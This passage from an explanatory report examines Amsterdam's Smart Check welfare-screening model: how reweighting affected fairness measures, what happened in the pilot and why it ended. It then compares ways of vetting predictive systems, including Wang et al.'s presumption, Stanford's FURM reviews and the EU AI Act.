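However, the false positive share depends on how many of a group's applications are in order. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have counted it as fair. But with these base rates, applicants whose applications were in order would have had a 37% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch and a 28% chance if they were Dutch.

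### Reweighting the past

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when it fitted the model. Software documentation from mlr-org credits the technique to Kamiran and Calders (2012). In its usual form, each case gets the weight

(share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

Suppose 200 of the 500 Western applicants in the data and 300 of the 500 non-Western applicants were worth investigating. Each non-Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 0.83, and each Western one gets 1.25. For cases not worth investigating, the weights are swapped. After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

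This would correct caseworkers' mistake if they had been too quick to find fault with migrants, but it would train the model on a false pattern if the difference between the groups was real. The records alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model might still discriminate against groups such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

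### When measures of fairness conflict

The theorem behind this trade-off is narrower than Lighthouse Reports' claim that, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another.

Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating. In a group of n people, the system correctly flags n × p × sensitivity of them. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the n × (1 − p) people who are not worth investigating, so

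FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so the first factor in the equation is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White ones. If PPV and sensitivity are equal across the groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones.

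When two groups have different base rates, any two of PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate can be equal across the groups, but all three can't be unless the system produces no false positives or finds no cases.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for scores without a threshold. Suppose scores are calibrated in each group, and average scores are equal across groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it. Then either the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. Coming very close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. But in *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and Bynum (2023) found that many models roughly equalise all three of Chouldechova's measures within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately, and demonstrated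 this on five real datasets.

So narrowing one gap doesn't have to widen another. Suppose the city had ignored a third of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. That would have left about 35% of each group flagged. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 3 and the gap in sensitivity from 15 to 5, while the gap in PPV would have stayed at 6. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but there are good reasons not to do it. The city would have had to treat people differently because of their nationality, and it would have missed a third of the non-Dutch cases the model had found.

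The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the city's own measure. If a model flagged 35% of each group and wrongly flagged 12% of each, the groups would have equal false positive shares and equal PPV despite their different base rates. The wider gap after reweighting therefore resulted from how the city adjusted this model, and another method might have avoided it.

### What happened in the pilot

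Accounts of the pilot give different dates. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, dates it from April to August 2023, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The city wrote the register's description before the pilot ended, so July was probably the planned end. The start dates most likely differ because the pilot officially began in April and the model began screening all incoming applications in June. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in total.

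According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The base rates suggest that the threshold was probably too low, and the city could easily have raised it. The change in bias is harder to explain. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be. The first model had shown the opposite pattern.

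The city's account is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more credible because it draws on detailed results that the city calculated for Lighthouse Reports, while the city's summary gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the old screening, which would have left the city without caseworkers' decisions on the same applications for comparison, but the joint report says that a person reviewed each application as well.

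The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The same relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants.

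### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Staff had wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city could not say with certainty that the model did not discriminate. Requiring certainty is very demanding, because no pilot could prove that a system is entirely free of bias.

The city council's committee on social affairs received the final evaluation in February 2024 and asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April 2024 council members agreed to end the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, and the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) puts it in 2025, but both dates seem mistaken.

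The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have used the money to hire more people for personal contact with residents.

### What welfare recipients wanted

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022, long before the pilot, they nonetheless advised ending the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. They also called it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

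The city went ahead with Smart Check. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had changed only its inputs, whereas kidney patients had helped to change the aim of the American allocation system. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would have supported Smart Check, because "there was too much emotion in that group". But the council's argument about proportionality would apply even to an unbiased model, so reweighting could not address it. A better reply is that Smart Check screened for mistakes as well as fraud, and mistakes are probably more common than 3%.

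De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. This would use similar data for a purpose that recipients might have more reason to support.

It is unclear how well the Participation Council represented the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two of their three studies, participants rated their preference for a public servant or an AI program to handle a welfare claim, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims.

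On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner, and Britons would accept 5. Current claimants were less willing to use the program, by about 6 points on the scale in both countries. In the third study, where participants chose between two programs, claimants gave accuracy roughly as much weight as other people did, but speed only about half as much.

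Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, although the British participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants' willingness were off by less than a point on average. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

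These results are a good reason to ask welfare recipients what they want instead of guessing. They don't show that most recipients would have rejected Smart Check. The difference was only 6 points out of 100, but one member of the Participation Council recalled that "everyone was against it". The surveys were also about faster decisions with more wrongful rejections, while Smart Check only selected applications for investigation.

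### Whether the safeguards worked

De Zwart thinks that the city used every responsible-AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Plenty of evidence shows that the safeguards failed. The reweighted model did well in the bias test, but then seemed to show a different bias with new applicants. The city overrode the clearest objection it received from welfare recipients. Despite having several impact assessments and a readable model, it used a threshold that was too low, although its own figures showed how unusual the training data were. Some people the model wrongly flagged in the pilot may have faced real investigations.

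But the pilot was a safeguard, because the city measured what happened to different groups of real applicants and stopped within months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The Dutch probation service used the wrong OxRec formulas for seven years. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave in use.

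The pilot therefore worked as intended, but the checks before it were less successful. The best reason for stopping was that the model led to more investigations without being much better at choosing them, which defeated its main purpose. Bias was a weaker reason, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept because returning to the old process was also a decision.

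In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter sent the month before the pilot ended, the city executive agreed with its auditors that bias is at least as hard to detect in people as in algorithms. A draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to pilot random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. Random checks could show how often caseworkers overlook problems among people they rarely suspect. They would also reveal the true base rates, which Smart Check's designers did not have. The city also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

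## Tests and rules applied before and during use

Researchers, hospitals and lawmakers have devised more workable tests than Amsterdam's, which required certainty that Smart Check did not discriminate. Their tests differ in who has to prove what and in what happens to a system that fails.

### A presumption against predictive systems

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the strictest proposal, which is to treat predictive optimisation as illegitimate unless the developer shows otherwise. Their term covers the use of machine learning to predict an individual's future when a decision about that person is then based on the prediction.

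They went through 387 news reports, papers, web pages and other sources, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious effects on many people. The eight include COMPAS, Allegheny County's screening tool and the health-care cost score, which the company Optum sells as ImpactPro. The other five predict job performance, college dropout, loan repayment, suicide and life insurance risk. Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws:

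1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, for example because it doesn't show whom an intervention would help.
2. The recorded target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will score.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
5. When base rates differ between groups, no technical fix can equalise every kind of error.
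6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff time, which uses up much of the promised saving.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Even a very large dataset may not represent the people a system is used to assess. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts there to jail too many people.

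Wang and colleagues found some evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight systems, for a total of 56 findings. They class the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of these, including all seven for the life insurance score, and attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. The findings are a weak basis for concluding that all eight systems fail, but a better argument for requiring developers to produce the evidence, which they hold.

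To rebut the presumption, a developer would have to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws. Wang and colleagues would demand more from governments than from companies, and more from systems that impose burdens than from those that provide opportunities. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would also do serious harm.

One alternative is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Another is to rank broad categories of people, as American states did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Health workers got early access, partly as a reward for the risks they had taken, and older people came before younger ones. People could argue about these categories and work out roughly when their turn would come.

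### Compared with what

Several of the seven flaws also affect human decisions. Judges can't foresee spur-of-the-moment crimes either, and their errors also fall unevenly when base rates differ. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, therefore think officials should ask whether the digital procedure works better than the human one, not whether it is perfect. They still want officials to proceed case by case and look for demonstrable improvements over the status quo. So both sides expect whoever adopts a system to justify it, but they disagree about what counts as a justification. On Coglianese and Lai's view, a system with all seven flaws could pass if the existing process is worse.

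Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, try to put a number on the comparison. They calculate

benefit to the public / (cost of the system − savings to the government).

If the savings exceed the cost, they call the ratio infinite, because the public gains and the government pays nothing overall.

One example is a tool that advises New York City judges on pretrial release. Assuming that judges using it would achieve only a quarter of the gains in the earlier simulation of bail decisions, it would prevent about 1,000 detentions a year. Each avoided detention is worth about $3,200 to the defendant in freedom and earnings, and saves the government $34,500. The tool therefore pays for itself if it costs less than $34.5 million a year.

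The savings are doubtful. Ludwig and colleagues assume that an avoided day in jail saves a fifth of the average daily cost of $1,500, but they note that staffing at the city's Rikers Island jail hardly changed when its population fell sharply. Their estimate of how judges would respond is also an assumption. They recommend more research on such tools rather than immediate expansion.

They also value freedom at about $2,200 for an average jail stay of 115 days, or $19 a day. Many people would put it much higher. A higher value would make a tool that releases more people look even better, but it would also make it harder to justify jailing anyone because of a prediction. Comparing the tool with judges can't settle whether the city should jail people on that basis.

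In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the arguments that machines decide better than people and that they improve people's decisions, calling both "far too optimistic" for decisions about humans. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills is evidence that a score can improve people's decisions, but it covered only one county, and the size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain.

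### Questions to ask before building a model

Coston and colleagues object to checklists of steps to complete before release, because such lists make release the default. Their own questions are meant to help an organisation decide whether a predictive model should inform the decision at all. The questions cover validity, value alignment and reliability. A reliable system gives consistent output when different people use it at different times and under different conditions.

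Suppose a city housing office wants to predict which tenants who are behind on rent will lose their homes, so that its advisers can call the 200 at highest risk each month. Coston and colleagues would have the staff first write down the question they would ask an oracle who knew the future, such as "Will this household lose its home within a year if we don't call?"

The office's records show only evictions ordered by a court, so they miss tenants who moved out after a landlord threatened them. They also include tenants advisers have already helped. If the advice worked, the kinds of tenants who usually got it will look safe, just as asthma patients did in the pneumonia records. If the records come from a period when the city banned most evictions, the model will underestimate today's risk.

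To check value alignment, the office would ask tenants whether they want such calls and who else might see the list, since a landlord could use it to turn people away. To check reliability, two clerks could enter the same 50 cases separately and compare the scores. Finally, the staff would state what the model adds to their existing information. If ranking tenants by months of unpaid rent finds nearly as many households at risk, the office doesn't need a model.

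The questions don't set a threshold for approving a system. Coston and colleagues present them as a sketch that still needs to be developed with practitioners, and say that good answers on validity would not be enough to justify a system. If no one else reviewed the answers, the housing office would be judging its own proposal. Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review them, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects.

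### Fair statistics and unfair institutions

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubts that tests of a model can show whether people are treated fairly. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including its staff, rules and appeals process.

Vendors of software that scores job applicants' video interviews advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but random scores would also pass, since they favour no group. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether its scores predict job performance. One product gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

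Decision makers can also respond to the same scores in ways that produce unequal outcomes. Narayanan quotes research finding that Kentucky's pretrial risk score benefited White defendants more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Testing the score alone would not have revealed this difference between judges.

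Narayanan goes too far in writing that algorithms' statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. When a hospital automatically enrols patients who score above a cut-off, changing what the score predicts has a direct effect on who gets a place. Narayanan's argument is stronger for systems that staff can ignore.

Coston's questions, like most such procedures, begin with a statement of the goal. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract and discover their priorities only by choosing between specific policies. Similarly, people objected to the survival score for allocating kidneys once they could see how many transplants each age group would lose. An organisation assessing value alignment should therefore expect to revise its stated goal after it sees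 what a model would do.

### Stanford's reviews

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, requires a review of every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes these reviews, which are meant to identify fair, useful and reliable models (FURM). Reviewers first consider whether the hospital should use the model, then how to install it, and then how to measure its effects.

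Simulating a model together with the staff who would act on it gives an estimate of its usefulness. Suppose a model flags 20 patients a day, five of them correctly, and a nurse has time to check eight. If the nurse picks flags at random, the hospital will find two of the five cases on average. A second nurse would raise that to four. With one nurse, a better model with eight correct flags out of 20 would raise it only to 3.2. The hospital can make this comparison before it pays for either the nurse or the better model.

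Financial analysts then estimate the cost of the model, its upkeep and the extra staff and care. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model costs over $200,000. For the ethical review, interviewers ask developers, clinicians and patient representatives questions such as who is responsible if the model fails, whether staff can switch it off and what patients should know about it. They look especially for conflicts between what these groups want.

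By early 2024 the hospital had assessed six proposals, and two had gone forward.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financially self-sustaining | Went forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving inpatient records and billing codes | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
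| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack | 150 | No | No |

Callahan and colleagues give financial reasons for holding proposals back. The cancer plan, for example, needed full-time nurses to reach relatively few patients.

The two projects that went forward did so despite ethical concerns. Reviewers warned that the billing tool could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. They also noted that the arterial screening, meant to reduce missed cases among patients who are not White men, would mostly reach White patients. Hospital leaders favoured projects whose ethical problems staff could monitor or fix by changing the workflow. That is reasonable, but a hospital cannot impartially judge a tool that might raise bills if it earns more when bills go up.

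The plan is for a hospital to first run a model without showing staff its output and check that it behaves as intended. The hospital then starts using the model, sometimes for randomly chosen cases, and measures what happens to patients. The monitoring plan can require staff to update the model if its performance falls below a set minimum.

Stanford was still using the reviews in January 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Its staff monitor whether each system keeps running properly, how well the model performs and how it affects operations. Other hospitals may find this hard to copy, since Stanford's team could complete only about one stage of one assessment a month, and UC Davis Health needed two years just to develop its review for bias.

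### What the EU AI Act requires

Stanford reviewed its systems voluntarily, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some of this work in the European Union. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for credit assessment, education, employment and law enforcement. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, who use it.

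- Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions. It sets no minimum.
- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
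- Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.
- Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit scores and certain insurance models to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who could suffer harm, what kind, and what they will do if it occurs.
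- Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation is broader than the one in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a score.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scores, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

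The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help organisations that, like Amsterdam, need nationality data to test a model for bias.

The Act covers accuracy and oversight more fully than the other standards. It requires output that deployers can interpret, but not an interpretable model. On feasibility, it requires competent overseers but does not require enough staff or services to help the people a system flags. For example, a school could use a dropout model in compliance with the Act and have no tutors for the students it identifies.

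The Act addresses value alignment mostly by implication. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. The maker of a score that predicts cost would have to state that cost stands in for need, which might prompt someone to object. But no article requires the target to match the deployer's goal. The Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve affected groups in the impact assessment, but Article 27 doesn't require it. Deployers also don't have to show that the system works better than what it replaces, which is the test Coglianese and Lai consider most important.

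### Who can stop a system

| | Who judges | When | Evidence | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' presumption | Whoever approves or challenges the system | Before deployment | The developer's answers to 27 questions | None, unless an authority adopts it |
| Coston and colleagues' questions | The organisation, perhaps with an outside board | Before building, then repeatedly | Written answers about the target, data and purpose | None, unless the organisation gives it to a board |
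| Stanford's reviews | The hospital's data scientists and executives | Before and during use | Simulations, costs, interviews and trial runs | Executives can reject or retire a system |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers, with public authorities able to check | Before sale or first use, then during use | Technical documents, test results, logs and impact assessments | Authorities can order changes or withdrawal |

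The Act gives public authorities the strongest powers. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, and breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Deployers must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Anyone can complain to the authorities.

But providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems certify their own compliance. Deployers must tell the authority the results of their impact assessments but don't need its approval. An authority will therefore depend heavily on evidence from organisations that want to use the system, or on complaints from people who may not know what went wrong. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability comprehensive but thinks it could end in "compliance theater".

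An authority that can order a system withdrawn also needs staff with the expertise to find the system's faults, like the Dutch inspectors whose findings led to OxRec's suspension.
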